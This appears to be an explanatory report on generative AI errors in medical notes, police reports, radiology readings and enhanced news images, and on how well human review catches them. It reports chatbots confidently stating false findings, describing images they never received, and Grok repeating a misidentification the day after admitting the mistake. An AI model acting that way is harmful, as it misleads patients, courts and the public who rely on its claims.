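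Such cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 accounts from people who chose to respond, one of whom said a letter was more accurate than usual. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians in everyday practice. Patients can also report only the mistakes they notice, and omissions are easy to miss.

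Ontario's auditor cites England as an example of stricter rules because April 2025 guidance told NHS organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the UK regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices. The regulator's latest guidance exempts software that only transcribes, but not necessarily software that suggests a diagnosis.

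### Time saved

Doctors have good reasons to want scribes. In a survey of Australian general practitioners cited by Gefen, the share who used one regularly rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. In a study of 263 clinicians in six US health systems, reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no control group, so other causes may explain some of the fall. Healthwatch England mentions a study of nine NHS services in London in which scribes shortened appointments and let services see more patients.

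Randomised trials have found smaller savings. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that one trial measured a saving of about 23 seconds per visit for one product, while another found no measurable improvement. For a doctor who sees 25 patients a day, that saves less than ten minutes a day. A scribe may still be worth having if it lets the doctor look at the patient instead of the screen, but carefully checking 25 notes could easily take longer than the time saved.

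### From a small error rate to many wrong records

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study by Asgari and colleagues with ties to the scribe company Tortus, the error rate looks low. Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. We can estimate what this would mean for a million notes under three assumptions:

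- Each note has 20 sentences.
- Errors are independent, so one false sentence does not make another more likely.
- Clinicians fully correct 90% of the notes that contain an error.

The share of notes with at least one false sentence is then 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 25.6%. The number that stay wrong is

1,000,000 × 0.256 × 0.10 = 25,600.

A doctor who sees 25 patients a day on 200 days a year writes 5,000 notes, so only 200 doctors would be needed to write a million in a year. Each of them would sign about 128 wrong notes a year, or roughly three per working week.

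The second assumption probably makes the estimate too high. A scribe that mishears a drug's name may repeat the error in several sentences. If each affected note had three false sentences on average, the same 294,000 false sentences would fall in 98,000 notes, and 9,800 of those notes would stay wrong. The third assumption is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If clinicians corrected only half of the affected notes, 128,000 would stay wrong in the independent case.

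Many of these errors would be trivial, but the calculation excludes omissions, which the doctors found for 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. It also doesn't show how many errors the scribes would add, since clinicians' own notes contain errors too. In the vendor's comparison, 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes contained hallucinations, a difference of 110,000 notes per million before anyone corrects the AI drafts.

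### Police reports from body cameras

Police officers use similar software to write reports, which may later serve as evidence against someone. In 2024 Axon, a large maker of body cameras, launched Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses an OpenAI language model to turn the transcript into a report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and signs it. At launch the software used only the audio, so a gesture or a silent search would be missing from the draft unless someone described it aloud.

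In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing two such products when a report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant told the television station Fox 13 that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The recogniser may have transcribed the film correctly. If so, the mistake came from the second stage, where the model treated the film's dialogue as part of the incident.

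Some errors in police reports written with AI are plausible. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, announced that they would not accept such reports. They described an otherwise excellent one that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

The time savings are uncertain here as well. The Heber City sergeant estimated that the software saved six to eight hours a week. But *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers with the software did not finish their reports any faster.

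A recording can show that a sentence in a signed report is false, but finding out whether the software or the officer introduced the error requires the first draft. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep its drafts. Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, to disclose that they used AI, and to record which footage the software used. A defence lawyer there can compare the recording, the draft and the signed report. The Australian specialist would have needed the recording, the first draft and the final letter to find out how the mushrooms got into her letter.

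## What happens when models interpret or reconstruct pictures?

When a doctor asks a model what an X-ray shows, or a newspaper reader asks it who is in a photograph, the model describes an existing picture, and someone can check the description against it. If the user instead asks the model to sharpen or complete the picture, it produces a new one, and the details it invents look like part of the original.

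### Chatbots compared with radiologists

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to four radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots. Each had to name the most specific diagnosis from a single image, without the patient's history. Exact answers earned one point and partly correct answers earned half a point. In November 2025 the same laboratory tested a newer Google model on the same cases and reported the results in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

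| | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, developer interface | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web | 51% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The best score by a model nearly doubled in about three months, but the test had only 50 cases, so the margin of error is wide (20% to 42% for GPT-5). Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

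The instructions also forbade any statement of uncertainty, so models had to state even uncertain answers as fact. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version of the test, which allows "I don't know" and asks for a confidence level from 0 to 4. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Across 200 cases, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

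Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', but did not lead on this measure. A model does better on it by declining questions it would get wrong, as with the error penalties described earlier.

### Why the scores differ so much

Models score much better or much worse on other tests. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-4 Turbo answered only 45% of that exam's questions correctly in an earlier study, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 70%. Gemini 3 Pro did better still, and radiologists gave low ratings to few of its image descriptions. But GPT-5.1 gained no statistically significant benefit from the images, so a good exam score can come largely from the text of the questions. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* cites results for the older ChatGPT-4o of 59% on a set of board questions with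 images and 19.9% in another study that gave it images alone.

At the other extreme, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven current products, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. A surgeon judged whether acting on each open-ended answer would be acceptable care, and 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Multiple-choice answers also needed sound reasoning to pass. Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed, and the failing answers expressed no doubt. No product passed more than a quarter of the cases.

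The researchers chose only cases with a feature they expected to mislead a model, such as a history that conflicts with the image, so the result is not an estimate of how often chatbots misread ordinary X-rays. No clinicians took the test for comparison. One of the researchers works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases.

All seven products failed the same 11 cases, but we would expect only about six such cases if each product had failed at its own rate independently of the others. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. Part of the overlap may be because some cases are harder than others, but a patient who checks one chatbot's reading against another's may still get the same mistake twice.

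### Findings that are not in the scan

In one RadLE case, an X-ray showed a swelling where the tube from a kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed the swelling. It reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys looked normal, and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease. A doctor who accepted this reading would leave the swelling untreated and might test the patient's relatives for a disease the patient didn't have.

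The rate of such false findings depends on a model's specificity:

specificity = cases correctly reported as free of a finding / all cases free of it

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared models with radiologists on a balanced set of questions about chest X-rays. The radiologists were more accurate than every model. The multimodal models that did use the image had a specificity 14 to 35 percentage points below that of both radiologists. Among 1,000 X-rays without pneumonia, a radiologist with a specificity of 90% would wrongly report it in 100, and these models would do so in 240 to 450. A full report has many places for a false finding because it covers the heart, lungs, bones and any tubes or implants. But the study asked separate questions, so its figures are not error rates for whole reports.

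*ABRA* (2026) separates finding an abnormality from the work that follows. It tests models as agents that operate the software radiologists use to view and mark scans. In half of the conditions, the agent received the correct findings and only had to enter them, while in the rest it had to find them itself. The table shows outcome scores from 0 to 1 for marking abnormalities and for grading breast images on BI-RADS, a standard scale.

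| Model | Marking, findings given | Marking, model must find them | BI-RADS, findings given | BI-RADS, model must find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Most agents could produce a complete, correctly formatted record but could not find the information that belonged in it. Some smaller models also changed correct findings that they only had to copy.

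In hospitals, scans often come with a written report, which can hide this weakness. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 cases. On 20 cases chosen because the models and expert panels disagreed, the models did better than the panels. But the models relied on radiologists' work. Some runs accidentally used copies of the radiology reports that were too low in resolution to read, and most models' average scores fell even though they still had the scans. With neither scans nor readable reports, models sometimes made up diagnoses, as in the mirage tests.

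### Chatbots and cleared medical devices

RadLE's first version and ClinEdge tested general products that anyone can use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device for a stated purpose, such as flagging possible bleeding on a head scan so that a radiologist reads it sooner, and the manufacturer has to submit evidence for that purpose. A chatbot that answers questions about any picture has not been through this process. Its error rate is therefore little guide to how well a cleared device works, and FDA clearance of such a device is no evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

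Medical training alone does not put a model in the second category. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a model that drafts radiology reports, lists FDA-cleared commercial products separately from research models, open models and previews. It argues that general models fail on complex cases because they lack specialist knowledge. That may be true, but specialist training did not eliminate overconfidence in the second RadLE test, where the open and medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know which version of a product the regulator cleared, for which task, and how well that version performs on the hospital's own scans.

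### Naming what a news photograph shows

Many people ask chatbots where news photographs come from. In August 2025, the news agency AFP published a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza. When users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about the picture, Grok answered that it showed a different girl, in Yemen in 2018. A French politician who had posted the photograph was then accused of spreading disinformation. When challenged, Grok replied that it had been wrong, but it gave the same answer again the next day.

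Grok may have matched the new picture to an older, widely published one with a similar subject. A model cannot have learned the caption of a photograph taken after its training, but a strong resemblance to an older picture can lead it to give a specific name and date. A reverse image search instead looks for earlier copies of the same picture. If the photograph had come from Yemen in 2018, such a search might have found a copy from that year. Finding none would be a reason to doubt Grok's answer, though it would not prove that the picture was new.

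### Why enhancement cannot recover a face

Suppose four neighbouring points on a face have brightness values of 40, 160, 40 and 160, perhaps because of a scar. A distant camera merges them into one pixel with the average value, 100. Four points of plain skin, each with a value of 100, would produce the same pixel. Software that turns the pixel back into four therefore can't determine from the recording whether there was a scar, and a generative model chooses based on the faces in its training data.

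Shrinking the enhanced picture again doesn't show whether the choice was right, because both versions shrink to 100. PULSE, a research tool that Duke University released in 2020, searched for sharp faces that would match a pixelated one when shrunk. It produced a white man's face from a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama.

Some image processing does not invent detail. Brightening a picture changes the recorded values by a fixed rule, and another examiner can repeat the change. Combining several frames of a video can recover real detail, because each frame records the face from a slightly different position. A mask is harder to deal with than blur, because the camera never recorded the mouth and chin.

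### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos showed the agent wearing a mask. Within hours, pictures of an unmasked man in the same gear circulated online. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, traced them to altered frames from one bystander's video. Users of X had uploaded images of the agent and asked Grok to remove the mask, and Grok had generated the rest of his face. Some versions showed him smiling, and others with both hands on his phone. Tuquero could not establish which accounts had posted the viral images first.

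The pictures spread with a name, Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes what happened to two men with that name. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told a local newspaper that he did not work for ICE, never went by "Steve" and had 20 inches of hair. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

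The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The newspaper said that the agent had no known affiliation with it and that it was monitoring what it believed to be a coordinated disinformation campaign. The Star Tribune, NPR and other outlets identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

Nobody has shown that Grok misidentified the agent as Steve Grove, and NPR could not determine where the name came from. According to Tuquero, the gun shop owner resembles the man in the generated images, so someone may have matched his photograph to the invented face. The name may also have started as a separate rumour that the pictures then made more believable. Either way, people mistook a generated picture of a nonexistent person for a photograph of the killer.

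Hany Farid, a specialist in digital image analysis at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details" and that the resulting image can be clear but useless for identifying anyone. A sharp enhanced face can therefore mislead more than the blurred original, which shows how little the camera recorded.

### The enhanced still of Alex Pretti's killing

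On 24 January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. A blurred frame from a bystander's video showed him falling beside an agent with a handgun. Someone used AI to sharpen the frame, and social media users shared the result thousands of times.

Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the enhanced image with the original. The general shapes matched, but in the enhanced version a kneeling agent was missing his head and hands, and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. The bottom of a man's boot in one corner had become something like a block of dirty ice. The kneeling agent's head should have been where another agent's hand was, so the model had apparently combined two overlapping shapes into one plausible shape.

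Small details mattered here because officials disagreed about Pretti's gun. The Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, reportedly said agents shot him because he was "brandishing" it. Local authorities said agents had already taken the legally registered gun from him. An enhanced picture that moves a hand or reshapes a weapon could appear to settle that dispute using details no camera recorded.

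In *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026), Farid told the Minnesota Star Tribune that the picture was harder to judge than many fakes because it combined something real with hallucinated elements. Calling it fake could seem like denying the shooting, which was real. The missing head at least revealed the alteration, and a picture with a convincing head and two hands would have been more dangerous. Farid considers apps that claim to detect AI images unreliable and does not recommend them, but in this case the picture could be reliably checked against the original video.

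### Enhanced images in court

The leading American ruling is *State v. Puloka*, from a Washington state court in 2024. Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a shooting outside a bar near Seattle and claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered an AI-enhanced version of a bystander's phone video, with about 16 times as many pixels as the original.

The judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts admit a new scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it, and forensic video analysts had not accepted this one. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court also found that the software showed what a model calculated "should be shown" instead of what happened. It added that the risk of prejudice outweighed the video's value as evidence, because the video would capture the jury's attention. The ruling did not exclude the original recording.

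Quinn Emanuel compares the case with Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 trial in Wisconsin, where the defence objected even to enlarging a video on a tablet. The firm argues that judges without a common standard have to improvise and may reach inconsistent results.

Later decisions have not set that standard. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that it should pass a reliability hearing, but the evidence in that case was a chatbot's financial calculation. In 2025 a California judge dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. That case concerned deception, whereas someone who enhances a video may believe the result is accurate. A witness in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched for cases in which a party had offered a generative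 model's conclusions without an expert, and found none.

The Star Tribune states that the enhanced Pretti image would never be admissible in court. That is probably right if someone offers it as proof of what the agents did. But admissibility depends on what an image is offered to prove. If Steven Grove sued over the posts about him, he could offer Grok's picture to show what people had circulated, without suggesting that it showed a real face.

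### The proposed federal rule

Under Rule 702, US federal courts already require expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. The rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. According to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, for example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

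A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the expert standard to such "machine-generated" evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Public comment closed in February 2026. On 7 May the committee decided not to advance the rule for now.

Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains why in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

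The committee's redraft covers only "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and show that the system used sound data and reliable methods, and applied them reliably to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate. A draft note adds that judges should consider whether the output can be reproduced. Grok's unmasked images of the agent would do badly on this test, because he smiled in some versions and not in others. The rule would not have changed the outcome in *Puloka*, because that case was in a state court and the defence did offer an expert.

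Bellin would fill the gap with the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a witness from repeating someone else's out-of-court statement as proof that it is true. Furman's report says that rule is unlikely to apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Both start from that difficulty, but the committee responds by asking for proof of reliability, a requirement that suits a tested enhancement program better than a chatbot's remark about a photograph.

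The committee also has a working draft of a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but sees no need to adopt it yet, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues. Under the draft, a party that called an image wholly or partly fabricated would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the image was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Placing the original frame beside the Pretti still would meet the first requirement.

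Neither draft is close to becoming law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form, and the redraft would need a new round of public comment. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* refers to a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the two rules are necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a new rule takes effect, federal judges have to assess enhanced images under the general rules on relevance, authenticity, expert evidence and unfair prejudice.

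## Why do people rely on wrong outputs, and does human review catch them?

Organisations that use generative models usually leave the final decision to a person. A doctor signs the scribe's note, an officer signs the police report, and a radiologist decides what the scan shows. This safeguard works only if the person notices the model's errors, and experiments show that people often miss them.

### How to measure overreliance

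Overreliance means acting on a wrong output because one trusted it more than its accuracy warranted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts it with underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Researchers have to measure both, because someone who ignores every suggestion avoids overreliance but gets no help from the model.

The clearest way to measure reliance is to ask people for their own answer, show them the model's, and let them change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's. Suppose a doctor checks 100 X-rays for fractures and at first disagrees with the model on 30. The model is right on 20 of these and wrong on 10. The doctor then switches to the model's answer on 12 of the 20 it got right and 4 of the 10 it got wrong.

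- overreliance = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice first disagreed with = 4/10 = 40%
- underreliance = right advice rejected / right advice first disagreed with = 8/20 = 40%

The doctor's accuracy rises by eight percentage points because the advice corrected 12 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some studies compare only the accuracy of people with and without AI. Those studies would miss the four new errors. Other studies never ask participants for an answer before showing them the model's, so a participant who gives the same wrong answer as the model might have made that mistake without its help.

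### Wrong advice about scans

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

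Two later studies also compared readers by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast images, each with a right or wrong AI estimate of cancer risk.

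| Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right advice → wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false AI finding | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Correct next step for breast patients, right advice → wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

The mammogram and breast-care results compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each drop in performance may come from losing the help of right advice. The brain-scan study compares false findings with no AI at all, which isolates the harm from wrong advice, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings. Experience helped in all three studies, but wrong suggestions misled even very experienced mammogram readers.

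The early-stage trainees in Atman and colleagues' study did worst on cancers, where their share of correct decisions fell from 92% to 48% when the AI estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for advanced trainees.

AI feedback can improve accuracy overall even when some of it is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At these rates, the feedback would improve overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than about 74% of cases, since 13.4/(13.4 + 4.8) = 0.74. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, the threshold is about 58%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, though some,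 such as a missed fracture, may harm patients more than others.

A second human reader catches some of an AI's errors, but the rate varies with the type of finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms for large calcium deposits, 46% for tiny deposits and 21% for masses.

### When more explanation helps

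In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases, each with at least one CT or MRI scan. A control group worked without AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Average length | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
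|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 words | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 words | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step result differed significantly from the control group's. The list and the reasoning were about equally long, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a doctor something to test, while a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages the doctor from considering others.

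But GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, making only four errors in that format. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They also didn't ask the radiologists for an initial diagnosis, so some may have reached the same wrong answer on their own.

Another experiment found that extra detail in a model's advice mainly makes people more likely to agree with it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and technical data, and the researchers chose listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict, while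 others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the data, with explanations.

With the fuller display, participants followed more of the correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. They would have reached 75% by always following the advice, so the improvement does not show that they had learned to spot errors.

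Most of the effect came from listings where the photograph and data verdicts agreed. Seeing this agreement cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, with or without explanations. Agreement was no sign that the advice was right, because the researchers had kept the model's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in each. Showing participants that the verdicts conflicted had almost no effect.

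### Why pictures and recordings are hard to check

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note without the recording has to check it against memory or a transcript. If the speech recogniser misheard a drug's name, the transcript and the note will both contain the wrong drug. Healthcare Dive reports that scribes also choose an interpretation of unclear speech without telling the doctor, where a human note-taker might ask. The finished note then doesn't show which sentences came from unclear speech.

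Users of general chatbots may lack the training to check an answer even when they have the picture. For example, a person who photographs a mole may be unable to judge whether it looks like melanoma. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate. They may therefore trust a model most on questions where they are least able to catch its mistakes.

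A reasoning trace can also lead people to rely on a wrong output. In the Stanford mirage tests, models wrote detailed explanations about images they had never received, so a convincing description of a scan does not prove that the model used it. Long traces are also hard to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a record of an AI agent's steps. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

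When a draft omits something, reviewers have no text to check. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to compare drafts that clinicians used with drafts they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each and the discarded drafts 0.69, so clinicians seem to have avoided many bad drafts. But failures to refer a patient for more urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

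Some people make little attempt to check outputs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't try to understand the task first.

### How rare errors weaken vigilance

Checking takes time on every output but saves time only when there is an error. Suppose a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. The check saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check leads to an expected loss of 18 minutes per draft, which is less than the check takes. A busy reviewer who skips it is therefore acting sensibly, provided the 3% is accurate and an error does no harm beyond the ten lost hours.

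*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used these costs in an experiment with AI reviewers. When the researchers told the reviewers that 3% of drafts were faulty, they looked up 7.2 fewer facts on average than when they knew the true rate of 30%. AI reviewers do not get bored, so expecting few errors was enough to reduce checking. A low error rate quoted by a supplier could have the same effect on people, though this experiment did not test them.

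People also pay less attention after good results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent that sometimes made errors without visibly failing. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors right after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Participants also remained confident after missing errors, so they had little reason to look harder next time.

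Reviewers can also miss what they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it. The experiment tested unexpected objects rather than rare ones. A doctor who checks a note for wrong doses could similarly fail to notice that it describes an examination that never took place.

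### How many errors pass a signature?

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in two months. Suppose that 31.3% of the notes contain an error, the rate that Fox and colleagues found in their audit of three scribes. The number of faulty notes that pass is

notes × share with an error × (1 − detection rate).

Estimates of how many errors reviewers catch vary widely. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who were not checking medical notes, fixed half of the hidden errors that came right after a visible failure. *For the record* cites a result in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%.

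| Detection rate | Faulty notes signed | Per physician |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,545 × 0.313 × 0.50 = 1,181 | 38 |
| 88% | 7,545 × 0.313 × 0.12 = 283 | 9 |

The example assumes that a reviewer either fully corrects a faulty note or misses the problem. The two detection rates also come from different tasks, and neither was measured in tired doctors at the end of a clinic. Even at the better rate, each physician would sign about one faulty note a week.

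Good review also takes a lot of time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, 7,545 notes would take 566 hours, or about 18 hours per physician over the two months. According to Healthcare Dive, the malpractice insurer Texas Medical Liability Trust warns that doctors may put less effort into review as they come to depend on scribes.

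A second reviewer would catch only some of the errors that the first missed. If each independently caught half of the errors, a quarter would remain. In practice, more would probably remain, because the two are likely to miss some of the same errors and the second may trust the first. Senior professionals can miss errors too. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, gives the example of a US federal judge who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotes and cited a case that apparently never existed.

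### Disclaimers, specific warnings and required checks

Evidence is mixed on whether general disclaimers reduce excessive trust in AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays despite a warning that the system was unreliable. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite a study in which disclaimers did reduce excessive trust. Whatever its legal effect, the line "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help readers work out which sentence to check.

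The wording of a specific doubt also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. In their own experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw answers with no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or uncertain words highlighted in colour.

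Coloured words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step led them to search the web less and open fewer links, perhaps because the scores felt like a substitute for checking. No version reliably improved accuracy. Poor scores may partly explain this, since the researchers deliberately kept those of a model that could be overconfident when wrong.

Accurate warnings on particular sentences did improve accuracy in another experiment. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people answers about fictional company documents and quizzed them on the facts while letting them open the documents. Participants got 78.1% of the questions right without highlighting, 84.4% when suspicious sentences had a single colour, and 87.5% when different colours separated contradictions from unsupported claims. With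 written explanations added, they got 86.9%, yet they tended to rank the more detailed displays as more useful.

The conditions were favourable because the detector marked all 104 false sentences in the material. It also marked 19 true ones, so about 15% of its warnings were false alarms. Accuracy was lower when the researchers reversed the labels in a follow-up test. In ordinary use, a detector will miss some errors, especially those a model repeats consistently. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may then assume someone has checked the unmarked text.

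Warnings may also help people catch omissions. In *CARE* (2026), software flagged content missing from medical summaries, and all three clinicians in the test then marked more of the true omissions themselves. Three people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

A model can also withhold doubtful advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. When the AI sometimes gave no advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice it did give, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was appropriate, so the second group probably gave up useful help.

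Designs that make people think before they accept an answer are better supported by evidence than general disclaimers. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which such designs reduced overreliance but required more effort. For instance, users might enter their own answer in a form before seeing the model's. There is less direct evidence on requiring people to open the original recording or image.

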